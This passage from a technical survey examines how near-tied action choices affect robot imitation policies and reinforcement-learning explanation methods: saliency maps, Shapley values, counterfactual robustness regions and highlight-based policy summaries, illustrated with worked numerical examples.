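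In one experiment, Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with ones from a policy whose noise they had switched off, to remove any remaining conflict from the data. Flow matching's lead over regression shrank by more than half, from 20 percentage points (0.78 against 0.58) to 8 (0.72 against 0.64). They describe the narrowing as slight, but conflicting demonstrations may matter more than they acknowledge. The new demonstrations may also have been easier for regression to copy. They attribute flow matching's advantage to refining an action in several supervised steps, with noise added during training. A two-step policy that made no random choices in use performed about as well.

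Sparse data can't be the only reason policies lose modes. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started Push-T from a position where turning the block clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good, and put every demonstration in the same training batch as its mirror image. They trained ten diffusion policies with different random seeds. On average, a policy turned the block in its favoured direction in 97.6 per cent of runs, and eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 attempts. The favoured direction varied with the seed. Chi and colleagues had illustrated their even split with one position and their best checkpoint, so it may not be typical.

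Zhang and colleagues also calculated a noise-removal rule directly from the demonstrations, without training a network, and it produced both directions about equally often. The method can therefore represent both directions, but training tends to lose one. They argue that plans for the two directions look alike once training has added a lot of noise, so the network learns something close to their average, and small chance differences in training then push it toward one direction. When they paired each demonstrated action with nearby noise instead of random noise, the share of the less frequent direction rose from 2.4 to 35 per cent, and the robot placed the block no worse.

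"It prefers clockwise" correctly describes the behaviour of a policy that always turns the block clockwise from that position. The preference does not come from any advantage of turning clockwise, since the demonstrations favoured neither direction and a different seed might have reversed it. Training data that balances two options evenly can therefore produce a policy whose action probabilities are not nearly tied.

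Whether the loss matters depends on how people use the robot. Pan and colleagues mainly measure success at the task, and one good route is enough for that. Zhang and colleagues argue that a robot with only one route will fail if something blocks that route. They tested their policies only where every route was open, so they did not measure how much extra routes help when one is blocked. Recovering the lost routes also sometimes lowered the success rate. A humanoid robot that had always used the same arm to put a banana on a plate began to use each arm half the time, but its success rate fell from 75 to 60 per cent.

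Jia and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that a robot needs several modes at junctions but not in the long stretches between them. Their policy learns to start from random noise where similar past movements led to different next actions in the demonstrations, and to rely on the robot's recent movements elsewhere. In four tasks with real robots, the policy kept a good balance between routes, and its average success rate was 16.67 per cent higher than that of flow matching.

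## Saliency maps, Shapley values and counterfactuals for a near-tied choice

The maze and robot studies examined where each action led. Attribution methods instead score the features of the input, and at a near tie the scores depend heavily on which output the researcher chooses to explain. For some commonly used outputs, the scores are the same whether the question is why the agent went left or why it went right.

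### The same map for left and right

Suppose an agent stands at a fork with a coin down each branch. Feature x₁ measures how near the left coin is, from 0 for no coin to 1 for a coin in the next square, and x₂ does the same for the right coin. The agent's network computes a score, called a logit, of 3x₁ for left and 3x₂ for right, and a softmax turns these logits into probabilities. When x₁ is 0.80 and x₂ is 0.79, the agent goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.03), or 0.5075.

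The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes. Because the two probabilities add up to 1, anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount:

∂π(left)/∂x = −∂π(right)/∂x

The gradient of π(left) is 3 · π(left) · π(right) = 0.75 with respect to the left coin and −0.75 with respect to the right coin. The signs are reversed for π(right). A map that shows only the size of each gradient gives both coins 0.75 for either action, so the map used to explain going left is identical to the map for going right.

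Keeping the signs solves that problem, but the gradients still scale with the product π(left) · π(right), which is largest at an exact tie. If we remove the right coin, the probability of going left rises to 0.92 and the gradients shrink to 0.23 and −0.23. The map is therefore more than three times as bright when the agent is undecided as when it has a clear favourite. If we remove both coins, the gradients return to 0.75 and −0.75, so a gradient map can't distinguish two strong reasons that balance from no reason for either action.

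With more than two actions, the gradient of each probability is

∂π(a)/∂x = π(a) · [∂z_a/∂x − Σ π(b) · ∂z_b/∂x]

where z_a is the logit of action a and the sum runs over all the actions. The map for one action therefore subtracts a probability-weighted average of the maps for all of them. The ladder agent climbs with probability 0.27, walks right with 0.26 and jumps right with 0.24. Suppose the visible floor to the right raises the logits of the two rightward moves at a rate of 1 and does not affect the others. The weighted average is then 0.50. The floor's gradient is 0.27 × (0 − 0.50) = −0.135 for climbing and 0.26 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.130 for walking right. An unsigned map would highlight the floor more strongly as a reason for climbing than as a reason for walking towards it.

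Mapping a single logit avoids the subtraction, but the map then depends on details that do not affect behaviour. A second network with logits of 3x₁ − 3x₂ for left and 0 for right has the same policy as the first. In the first network, each action's map highlights one coin. In the second, the map for left highlights both coins and the map for right is blank.

A safer output to explain is the log ratio of two named actions:

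∂/∂x ln[π(a)/π(b)] = ∂z_a/∂x − ∂z_b/∂x

Other actions no longer affect the result, and it no longer grows brighter at a tie. The coins score 3 and −3 in every state and for both networks. When walking is compared with jumping right, the floor correctly scores 0 because it favours neither.

### Which output a perturbation map explains

Greydanus (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, proposed a different kind of map because gradient maps of Atari agents were generally poor. The method blurs one small region of the screen at a time and measures how much the network's outputs change. If s is the original screen and s′ the blurred one, each region gets two scores:

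policy score = ½ |π(s) − π(s′)|²

value score = ½ [V(s) − V(s′)]²

Here π(s) is the whole list of action probabilities and V(s) is the network's estimate of future reward. The videos show the policy score in blue and the value score in red. Neither formula includes the action the agent took, so the blue map explains the whole distribution. That suits an agent that samples, provided the map isn't presented as an explanation of one sampled action, such as going left.

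In *Explain Your Move* (2019), Puri, Verma and colleagues set out to explain a particular action. They assume greedy play and work from action values. In one of their chess positions, White plays a bishop move that traps Black's queen and rook. White's own queen takes no part in the trap, but removing it from the board lowers the value of every move, so older methods highlight it. To avoid this, Puri and colleagues turn the action values into probabilities with a softmax and measure the drop, Δp, in the chosen action's probability when they remove a feature. They also measure how far the removal changes the relative standing of the other actions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. The final score is

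S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), where K = 1/(1 + D)

The score is low if removing the feature barely affects the chosen action, or if it also rearranges the alternatives.

The methods give different scores at a near tie. Suppose actions A, B and C are worth 5.01, 5.00 and 3.00, and removing a feature changes one or more of these values by 2. The table compares the policy score, computed from the softmax of the values, with the score from *Explain Your Move* for action A. It also includes a simpler measure, the drop in the chosen action's value, which Iyer and colleagues proposed in 2018.

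| Effect of removing the feature | Policy score | Drop in A's value | Score for A in *Explain Your Move* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers A | 0.12 | 2 | 0.53 |
| Raises B | 0.14 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Lowers A and B | 0.05 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Lowers all three | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The drop in A's value gives no credit to the feature that lowers B's value, even though the agent would choose B without it. It also gives full credit to a feature that doesn't affect the choice. The score from *Explain Your Move* handles both cases sensibly, but it gives little credit to the feature that supports both A and B, which may be the main reason the agent considers either. When A and B are nearly tied, the score mostly explains why the agent chose A over B.

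Equivalent actions similarly lower a feature's score. If A is worth 5 and the only alternative is worth 3, a feature whose removal lowers A's value to 3 scores 0.55. If the designers give A a second name, without changing the game itself, the same feature scores 0.23 because it now supports two actions.

Puri and colleagues tested their maps on forty chess players, who solved 72 per cent of puzzles with the maps and 57 per cent without them. The players solved 41 per cent with Greydanus and colleagues' maps and 25 per cent with Iyer and colleagues' maps. The researchers also compared the maps with the judgements of three experts on 100 further puzzles, each with a single correct move. These tests are good evidence for positions where one move stands out, but they don't cover near ties. A more relevant example in the paper shows separate maps for the top three moves in one position. A pawn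 on g7 stands out only in the map for a queen move that protects it. At a near tie, viewers can use such maps to see which reasons the leading actions share.

### Testing claims drawn from the maps

Even when a map describes the chosen output correctly, people may read too much into it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 saliency-based claims about agents. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is hard to see what observation could refute that.

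Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims by moving objects and editing the score in versions of Atari games that allowed these changes. They compared three kinds of saliency map.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and people often say that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim at it. The saliency map of one frame highlighted the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead it grew weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The highlight therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

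In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent collected less reward, to differing degrees, but the score stayed about as salient as before. Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27). So the agent was using the score in some way, but the maps didn't show how much its behaviour depended on it.

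The third claim was that Amidar agents pay more attention to enemies that are closer. In recorded play, one of the five enemies became more salient when it was nearer, with a correlation of −0.28 between distance and saliency. But when the researchers moved that enemy closer or further away, the correlation was only −0.03, and it was also close to zero for the other four.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. Near ties are another reason for caution, since a highlight in a map of action-probability changes can fade simply because the choice has become less close, as in the coin example. At a near tie, it is more informative to change the feature in the game and report how far each action's probability moves. Removing the right coin, for example, raises the probability of going left from 0.51 to 0.92.

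### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Changing one feature at a time can mislead when features work together. Shapley values deal with this by considering every combination. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it, and in an explanation the features are the players. Imagine revealing the features to the agent one at a time and recording how much the output changes when each one appears. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. With two features, the value of the first is

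φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1,2) − v(2)]

where v is the output when the agent knows only the features in brackets. The contributions of all the features always add up to v(all) − v(none).

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply Shapley values to three outputs. Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes a given action. When some features are unknown, they average the agent's action probabilities over all states that match the known features, giving more weight to states the agent visits more often. Outcome is the future reward the agent would collect if it had to follow that averaged policy in the state being explained but could see every feature in all other states. Prediction is an estimate of future reward with the agent's behaviour unchanged.

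Their example is a vehicle that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. At the second, it points left and gives 2 miles. Each move has a reward of -1, and arriving has a reward of 10. Turning left at the first junction would lead to the destination by an equally short route, but a wrong turn at the second junction ends the journey. The table shows how much the sign's direction and distance contribute to each output.

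| Output | First junction: direction | First junction: distance | Second junction: direction | Second junction: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Prediction | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The options at the first junction are exactly tied in value but not in probability, since the vehicle always turns right. The sign explains the turn but doesn't affect the reward. Someone shown only the behaviour scores would think the vehicle needed the sign to do well there. The same thing happens in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, where every first guess is equally good but the agent always opens with the same one. The empty board therefore scores highly for behaviour and zero for outcome.

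Outcome scores can also be zero when actions are not tied. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek describe a grid in which going north is best in every square. The agent can choose well without knowing its coordinates, so both have outcome scores of zero.

That grid also shows the problem with presenting an explanation of the value function as an explanation of the choice. Going north is worth 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper ones. An observer who knows neither coordinate predicts 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row lowers the prediction to 8, so the vertical coordinate receives a score of −0.5. The agent would have gone north in either row, so the score does not show that this coordinate affected its decision.

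Behaviour scores can also mislead, because they measure probability without regard to value. In one square of another of the 2023 grids, the horizontal coordinate adds more than the vertical one to the probability of the best action. Yet the two contribute equally to the outcome, because knowing only the horizontal coordinate also makes the worst action more likely. Partial information can even lower the expected return. In one square of a five-state grid, the agent's expected return is 6.83 if it knows neither coordinate, 7 if it knows only x, 6.5 if it knows only y, and 7 if it knows both. The formula gives x a contribution of 0.33 and y a contribution of −0.17. When features were removed in every square instead of one, both coordinates were useful on average, with contributions of 1.43 and 0.64.

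### Large contributions behind a small total

For behaviour, the rule that contributions add up takes the form

Σ φᵢ = π(a|s) − average of π(a|S) over the states the agent visits

A small total can therefore contain large contributions that cancel. In a simple example from the 2025 framework, an agent circles a grid of four squares clockwise. Each square has a number and a colour, and two are green. In the green square numbered 3, the agent always goes north. The probability of going west is 0 there and 0.25 on average across the grid, so the contributions to going west must add up to −0.25. The number contributes −0.375 and the colour +0.125. The colour's contribution is positive because the agent goes west from the other green square.

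At a near tie, the contributions can cancel almost completely. The fork with two coins shows this when the starting point is "no coin" instead of the agent's average behaviour. The probability of going left is 0.500 with no coins, 0.917 with only the left coin, 0.085 with only the right coin and 0.5075 with both. The left coin's Shapley value is +0.419 and the right coin's is −0.412, for a total of 0.0075. At an empty fork, both contributions are zero. If the explanation lists the contributions separately, Shapley values, unlike the gradient, distinguish an agent pulled strongly in two directions from one with no reason to prefer either.

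The baseline matters as much as the features. Suppose the ladder agent climbs in 5 per cent of its moves overall and walks right in 40 per cent. With this average behaviour as the baseline, the contributions to climbing add up to 0.27 − 0.05 = +0.22, and those to walking right add up to 0.26 − 0.40 = −0.14. The features appear to encourage climbing and discourage walking, although the two actions are almost equally likely. The contributions correctly explain why each action is more or less common here than usual, but not why the agent climbs instead of walking.

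Beechey and colleagues prove that averaging a feature's behaviour scores over the states the agent visits always gives exactly zero, because the baseline is itself an average. A chart of these averages for "going left" would therefore show only zeros for every agent. But Shapley values can be added across actions, so to explain "going right" at the ladder, we can add each feature's contributions to walking right and jumping right.

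Shapley values also don't show which features the network uses. The vehicle's direction and distance scores would be 0.25 each even if its program ignored distance, because either one is enough to tell the junctions apart on this route. An alternative calculation treats the features as independent and gives an unused feature a score of zero, but it depends on what the vehicle would do at signs that never occur, such as one that points right and gives a distance of 2 miles.

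People can also find a plausible explanation for a wrong value. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues explained why a taxi's vertical position mattered much more than its horizontal position in one state. They later reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values. They thought the original discussion was not entirely wrong, but that it considered only some of the feature combinations.

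Exact Shapley values are practical only for small problems, because each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to estimate them. They then correct the total by dividing its error equally among the features. At a near tie, the individual contributions can still be far off after this correction. If the network estimated the two coins' contributions as +0.10 and −0.10, the correction would change them to about +0.104 and −0.096. The total would be exactly 0.0075, as it should be, but each coin would have only about a quarter of its true contribution.

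### Explaining an action by what would change it

Another approach asks how much the state would have to change before the agent did something else. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, change a feature by a small amount δ, let the change affect any other features that depend on it, and define importance as

|new action − old action| / δ

In a game of Blackjack, this measure gave the player's hand zero importance in most steps, because adding or removing one point did not change the decision to draw or stop. The hand is obviously relevant, so Wang and colleagues also measured the change in action value. By that measure, every feature was most important at the step closest to the boundary between drawing and stopping.

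At a near tie, the action-based measure depends almost entirely on δ. If we code left as 1 and right as 0, moving the left coin from 0.80 to 0.78 makes right the more probable action, so the importance is 1/0.02 = 50. Moving it to 0.795 doesn't change the more probable action, so the importance is 0. The value-based measure varies more smoothly, but it can assign importance to features that affect every action equally. Wang and colleagues give the example of crop pests, which reduce the harvest without affecting how much a farmer should irrigate. They recommend using the action-based measure by default and supplementing it with the value-based one.

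Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, avoid choosing δ by searching outwards from the state they want to explain. Each state is a short list of variables. Changing a number by 1 or changing a category, such as the direction the agent faces, counts as one unit of distance. The search moves one unit at a time and continues only through states where the agent takes the same action. These connected states form the robustness region, and the nearest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals.

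The program queries the agent directly, so it makes no approximation. But it assumes that the policy is deterministic, so for an agent that samples, it can describe only the argmax action. At the fork, the search would find that moving the left coin from 0.80 to just under 0.79 flips the choice. That is true under greedy play, but under sampled play the same change lowers the probability of going left by less than one percentage point.

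Elashkin and Grumberg first applied the method to value-learning agents in Taxi, a game on a five-by-five grid in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. They compared an untrained agent with agents halfway through and at the end of training.

| Situation | Untrained | Halfway | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi is at the passenger's location | North, into a wall (region of 9) | Pick up (3) | Pick up (3) |
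| Taxi must drive to the passenger | – | North, away from the passenger (1) | South (125) |

As the agent improved, the region for picking up shrank to three states, while the region for driving grew. The three states differ only in the destination, which doesn't matter until the passenger is on board. Moving the taxi or the passenger makes the agent drive instead. A small region can therefore mean that the agent has learned a precise rule or that it is confused, and Elashkin and Grumberg use both interpretations.

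The region of 125 states also contains a tie that the method does not reveal. The taxi starts in the second column of the top row, and the passenger is in the bottom-left corner. On the standard Taxi map, a wall separates the first two columns only in the bottom two rows, so the taxi can reach the passenger in five moves whether it goes west or south first. The two actions are equally good under the best policy, yet "south" is stable across 125 states. A large region shows that the agent ranks actions consistently, but the top-ranked action may be no better than another.

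### A region of two states

The near-tie question arises most clearly in the second environment, MiniGrid, where a PPO agent crosses an empty room to reach a goal square. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. In one state, with the agent at position (2,1) and the goal at (4,4), the most probable action is to move forward, but the robustness region contains only two states. Moving the agent up one cell makes it turn right. Elashkin and Grumberg describe the agent as being on a "razor's edge" and interpret the small region as a lack of confidence.

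When the agent turns affects how many actions it needs, which counts against the alternative explanation that several routes are equally short. The goal is two cells away in one direction and three in the other, so every route that never moves away from it covers five cells, but each turn takes an extra action. If the agent already faces down or right, it can go forward until it is level with the goal, turn once and go forward again, which takes six actions. If it starts by turning to the other of those two directions, it has to turn again later and needs seven.

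Moving forward is therefore strictly better, but only slightly. If reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and each step of delay reduced its value by 1 per cent, the two routes would be worth about 0.951 and 0.941. Estimation errors of a few hundredths would be enough to change which action ranks higher from one cell to the next, as happened with the Atari agents.

The small region also reveals a real flaw in the PPO agent. With the goal fixed at (4,4), an agent that always took the fewest actions would move forward in 12 positions when facing down and in 12 when facing right. These 24 states are connected, so its region would contain at least all of them. The PPO agent's region contains only two states, which means that it makes unnecessary turns nearby. Elashkin and Grumberg are right that its behaviour there is brittle, although each early turn towards the goal may add only one action.

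The region's size doesn't show whether the agent lacks confidence. Suppose the agent moves forward with probability 0.51 in this state and 0.49 in the neighbouring one. Its argmax action changes, but its behaviour hardly does. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, the argmax action would change in the same way, but the agent would have a definite preference in both states. Schaul and colleagues measure how much probability moves from one action to another, which is 0.02 in the first case and 0.90 in the second.

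A PPO network outputs these probabilities directly, so the check requires no new method. Whether the near-tie matters depends on the action values, which researchers would have to estimate separately. For agents that sample their actions, researchers could define the robustness region by a limit on how much the probabilities change, say 0.1, instead of by whether the argmax action changes. A change from 0.51 to 0.49 would then stay within the region, but a change from 0.95 to 0.05 would still fall outside it.

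## Pong and Pac-Man summaries that leave out near-tied states

The methods in the previous section explain a state that has already been picked, but a policy summary requires researchers to pick the states, because nobody can watch an agent in all of them. Most methods give each state an importance score and show the highest-scoring ones, often as short clips. These scores are meant to find states where the choice of action matters, so near-tied states often score low and are left out. However, the four common scores can rate the same state completely differently.

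### Four scores for one state

Huang and colleagues call a state critical if the agent greatly prefers a few actions to all the others. They measure this either by low entropy in the action probabilities or by the highest action value minus the average, which is the expected loss from acting at random for one step.

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) scores a state by subtracting the lowest action value from the highest, instead of subtracting the average. VIPER uses the same difference to weight states for its decision trees. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) uses a later version of HIGHLIGHTS that subtracts the second-highest value, so the score equals the action gap.

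The table gives the four scores for three invented states, each with three actions. The entropies are for a softmax policy with a temperature of 1, and states with low entropy count as important.

| Action values | Entropy | Highest − average | Highest − lowest | Highest − second-highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.9, 0 | 0.69 | 3.4 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10, 8, 8 | 0.67 | 1.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10, 9.9, 9.8 | 1.10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

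In the first state, two actions are about equally good and the third is disastrous. This state is the most important of the three by the original HIGHLIGHTS score, but by the action gap it is as unimportant as the last state, where any action will do. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 reduces the first state's entropy from 0.69 to 0.0005 nats.

Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction where going left is worth 10, going right is worth 9.9, and turning back and hitting a ghost is worth 0. A clip of a greedy agent shows it going left. Viewers correctly learn that the agent avoids the ghost, but they don't see that going right is almost as good. They may conclude that the agent prefers left, although a clip of another checkpoint might show it going right.

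Giving an action a second name changes every score except the highest minus the lowest. If the action worth 10 has two names, the action gap is zero no matter how bad the other actions are. In Miner, three actions move the agent left, so a state where only going left is safe would have an action gap of zero. Highest minus average falls from 3.4 to 2.5 if the best action in the first state has two names, and rises to 5.0 if the worst action does.

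The action gap is also of little use for continuous actions such as steering angles, because the best angle always has a neighbour with almost the same value. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) avoids this problem by training an adversary to disturb a robot's actions by a limited amount, then scoring states by how much value the robot can lose to such a disturbance.

### Critical states in Pong and on a highway

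Low entropy in a state is informative only if training encourages the agent to act randomly in other states. Ordinary training can produce an almost deterministic policy, which would make every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their driving agents with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a method that rewards entropy and learns action values alongside the policy.

Even so, Huang and colleagues found entropy less reliable than action values, because an agent can gain entropy without behaving more randomly. They give the example of action clipping, in which the simulator replaces any command outside the allowed range with the nearest allowed one. Suppose steering commands run from −1 to 1, and the car has to steer as far left as possible. If the agent spreads its commands evenly between −5 and −1, the simulator turns them all into −1, so the car always steers the same way. But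 the entropy is ln 40, or 3.7 nats, higher than if the agent spread its commands evenly between −1.1 and −1. The extra entropy comes from equivalent actions, and it makes a critical state look unimportant.

Huang and colleagues first used Pong to test how people respond to mistakes in a set of critical states. They divided 72 people into six groups. Five groups saw hand-assembled sets of states, each with at most one error. The error could be a missing critical state, an unimportant state presented as critical (in a mild or a serious form) or a wrong move. The sixth group was told only that the agent won 95 per cent of its games.

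Seeing a wrong move sharply lowered people's trust in the agent. Leaving out a critical state did not significantly lower it, nor did presenting an unimportant state as critical. People who saw either of the latter errors were somewhat more willing to take control from the agent, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). With only about 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the results do not establish that viewers will notice when a summary leaves out an important state.

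The main study used two real agents that steered a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 steps. The other had trained for 3,000 and crashed only slightly more often, about once every 640 steps, but it failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. The researchers recorded 10,000 steps of each agent and kept the 10 per cent with the highest value-based scores. They sorted these into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each.

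Sixty people judged both agents. One group saw critical states, another saw a minute of continuous driving, and the third saw random states. Only the people who had seen critical states took control from the worse agent significantly more often than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also gave the better agent higher trust ratings, but that difference was not significant. They took control less often overall than the other groups, so the critical states made people more trusting and better at telling the agents apart.

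### Choosing highlights from Pac-Man

HIGHLIGHTS makes its clips while the agent plays. In Amir and Amir's experiments, the program ran over 50 games and kept the five highest-scoring states, replacing the lowest whenever a higher-scoring one occurred. Each clip lasted 40 steps, so viewers could see what happened before and after the key state.

Amir and Amir summarized the play of three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. They showed 40 people summaries of two agents at a time, without the scores, and asked which agent they would choose to play for them. The odds of picking the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents.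 Clips from the start of play were especially misleading about the best agent, perhaps because it took more risks early on.

The most important moments can be very similar, so a second version of HIGHLIGHTS compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the higher-scoring of the two. This leaves room for less important moments of other kinds. In a test with 48 people, this version raised the odds of choosing correctly between the two weakest agents by a factor of 4.2.

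These experiments show that highlights help people pick the better agent, but neither tested whether people can predict what the agent will do at a near tie. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly points out that earlier user studies focused on how skilled and trustworthy people thought the agents were. In the first experiment, people comparing the 400-game and 2,000-game agents did best with HIGHLIGHTS, yet they were no more confident than with random clips. Amir and Amir suggest that people think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

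Pac-Man also suits the original score because the agent has at most four moves, and the worst one may well take it into a ghost. Amir and Amir warn that the score may make little sense when there are many actions, since it then depends on an action the agent would never consider.

### Clips of two agents disagreeing

Two good agents may treat the same states as important and act alike in them, so summarizing each agent separately can make them look the same. Amitai and Amir instead look for states where the agents choose different actions. While one agent plays, the program checks which action the other would choose. When they disagree, the program lets the second agent play on alone for a few steps, records where it ends up, and then returns it to the first agent's game. The agents later swap roles.

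To rank the disagreements, the program rescales each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1 and takes the highest in a state as that agent's value for the state. It then adds the two agents' values to get V, and scores the disagreement as

|V(state the first agent reaches) − V(state the second agent reaches)|

If the agents value the first state at 0.9 and 0.8 and the second at 0.3 and 0.4, the score is (0.9 + 0.8) − (0.3 + 0.4) = 1.0. The score is close to zero if one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right and both end up in the same place. Most disagreements between the two Atari checkpoints in the earlier example, which swapped actions worth 5.01 and 5.00, would also score low. But a disagreement between two very different plans would score low too if they led to equally good positions.

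Amitai and Amir tested the method with 74 people and three agents playing Frogger, a game about guiding a frog across a road and a river. The agents scored about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. People who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries, which are based on the action gap, often failed to identify the better agent. People who saw where the agents disagreed did significantly better in all three comparisons.

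Some people who saw the separate summaries thought the best agent was "indecisive", apparently because one clip showed the frog jumping back and forth between logs. But the agents always took their highest-valued action, so the jumping could not have come from a random choice between tied actions. This shows that a single clip can sway a viewer's judgement, and that it is hard to tell from video whether an agent is undecided.

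In a second study, 45 people compared agents that had learned different driving styles, such as keeping their distance or driving fast in the right-hand lane. Disagreement clips did significantly better in just one comparison, mainly because one HIGHLIGHTS summary happened to show its agent only in the bottom lane.

### Replacing the agent's choices with a default

Researchers can test importance scores directly by taking choices away from the agent and seeing whether it does worse. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, do this without using action values. When the agent first enters a state during a game, their program randomly keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a default, usually a repeat of the previous action. The program does the same each time the agent returns to that state during the game, and marks the game as a pass if the reward exceeds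 a threshold. Over many games, it ranks the states by how strongly keeping the agent's own action is associated with passing, using formulas that software engineers developed to locate bugs.

To check the ranking, the researchers let the agent choose its own actions only in the top-ranked states and used the default everywhere else. In Pong, the agent recovered 90 per cent of its performance when it chose in 21 per cent of states, which accounted for 42 per cent of its steps. With a random ranking, it needed 79 per cent of states. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, it needed 31 per cent of states, which accounted for 22 per cent of its steps.

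These results are the best evidence for leaving some states out of a summary. People have limited time, and more than half of the Pong agent's moves made little difference to its performance. For example, viewers learn almost nothing about how well the agent plays from a clip of the paddle drifting up instead of down while the ball is travelling away.

The evidence is weaker in other games. Pouget and colleagues tested 23 Atari games with the same general method of grouping similar screens. In nine of them, the agent had to make its own choices on more than 90 per cent of steps to recover 90 per cent of its performance. In six others it never recovered that much, partly because the program had sampled too little of the game to rank all the states that mattered.

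The ranking also depends on the default action, so it does not quite measure how nearly tied the actions are. In the state with action values of 10, 9.9 and 0, replacing the best action lowers the value by 0.1 if the default is the second action and by 10 if it is the third. With a random default, the average loss is 3.4, the same as Huang and colleagues' value-based score. Random defaults gave similar or slightly worse results in most games.

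### What viewers can miss

Small losses can add up. Choosing an action worth 9.9 instead of one worth 10 loses only 0.1, but doing so in 200 states loses 20, twice as much as one disastrous choice in the example. Pouget and colleagues found a related pattern in an initial experiment on a single game, CartPole. A strong and a weak agent chose the same action in 80 per cent of the states ranked in the top tenth by importance. They differed mostly in lower-ranked states, so a summary of the most important states would have made the agents look alike.

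A near tie can also mean that the agent has not learned that the choice matters. A self-driving car that has not learned about red lights might give every action at a red light about the same value. All the value-based scores would then leave red lights out of the summary, although a passenger would urgently need to know about them. Huang and colleagues recommend taking control in such states, but the passenger has to work out from the other examples that something is missing. Huang and colleagues also suggest showing further states, whether critical or not, to correct false impressions. Amir and Amir suggest combining importance scores from several agents, since a weak agent's scores may miss important states.

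*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a more general reason to show near ties. Situations where the agent is indecisive could reveal its limitations, while those where it is confident could reveal its capabilities.

In some agents, high entropy is a sign that a state is important. *CARL* (2025), which studies agents that take many actions to complete a task, found higher entropy in high-criticality states than in low-criticality ones. The effect size implies that a randomly chosen high-criticality state had higher entropy than a randomly chosen low-criticality one about 71 per cent of the time. The paper compares this to people hesitating over decisions with serious consequences. *DiVeR* (2026) likewise treats disagreement among a robot's sampled actions as a sign of a critical state. The robot's candidate actions were similar while its arm moved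 through empty space but varied more just before it grasped an object.

The opposite findings may come from differences in training. Without SAC's reward for randomness, an agent may be most uncertain where the right action is hardest to learn. Selecting low-entropy states, which finds the critical states for one kind of agent, could therefore leave them out for another.

Near ties can also mark a choice between plans. At the square where the maze-solving mouse's routes to the cheese and the corner split, it heads for the cheese with probability 0.46 and the corner with probability 0.44, so entropy is high. The low-entropy rule would probably leave this square out, although the mouse's destination is least certain there. A summary showing only the corridors before and after it would make the mouse seem sure of its destination throughout.

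### A critical state that looks like a toss-up

Rewarding entropy can make a critical state look unimportant. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which the agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, the agent picks again and earns 1 if its number is within 0.1 of zero, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it earns −1 whatever it does. A competent agent should choose the good state, where it can earn 1.

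With an entropy bonus at temperature 1, the value of a state is the log of the integral of e^Q over all actions. After multiplying by the discount factor of 0.99, the first choice has these values:

good: 0.99 × ln(0.2e¹ + 1.8e⁻²⁰) = −0.603

bad: 0.99 × ln(2e⁻¹) = −0.304

The bad state scores higher than the good one because the agent can act completely at random there, while the good state requires precision. Under this objective, the best policy, given by the softmax formula, chooses the bad state 57 per cent of the time and earns an average reward of about −0.15, although a reward of 1 is available.

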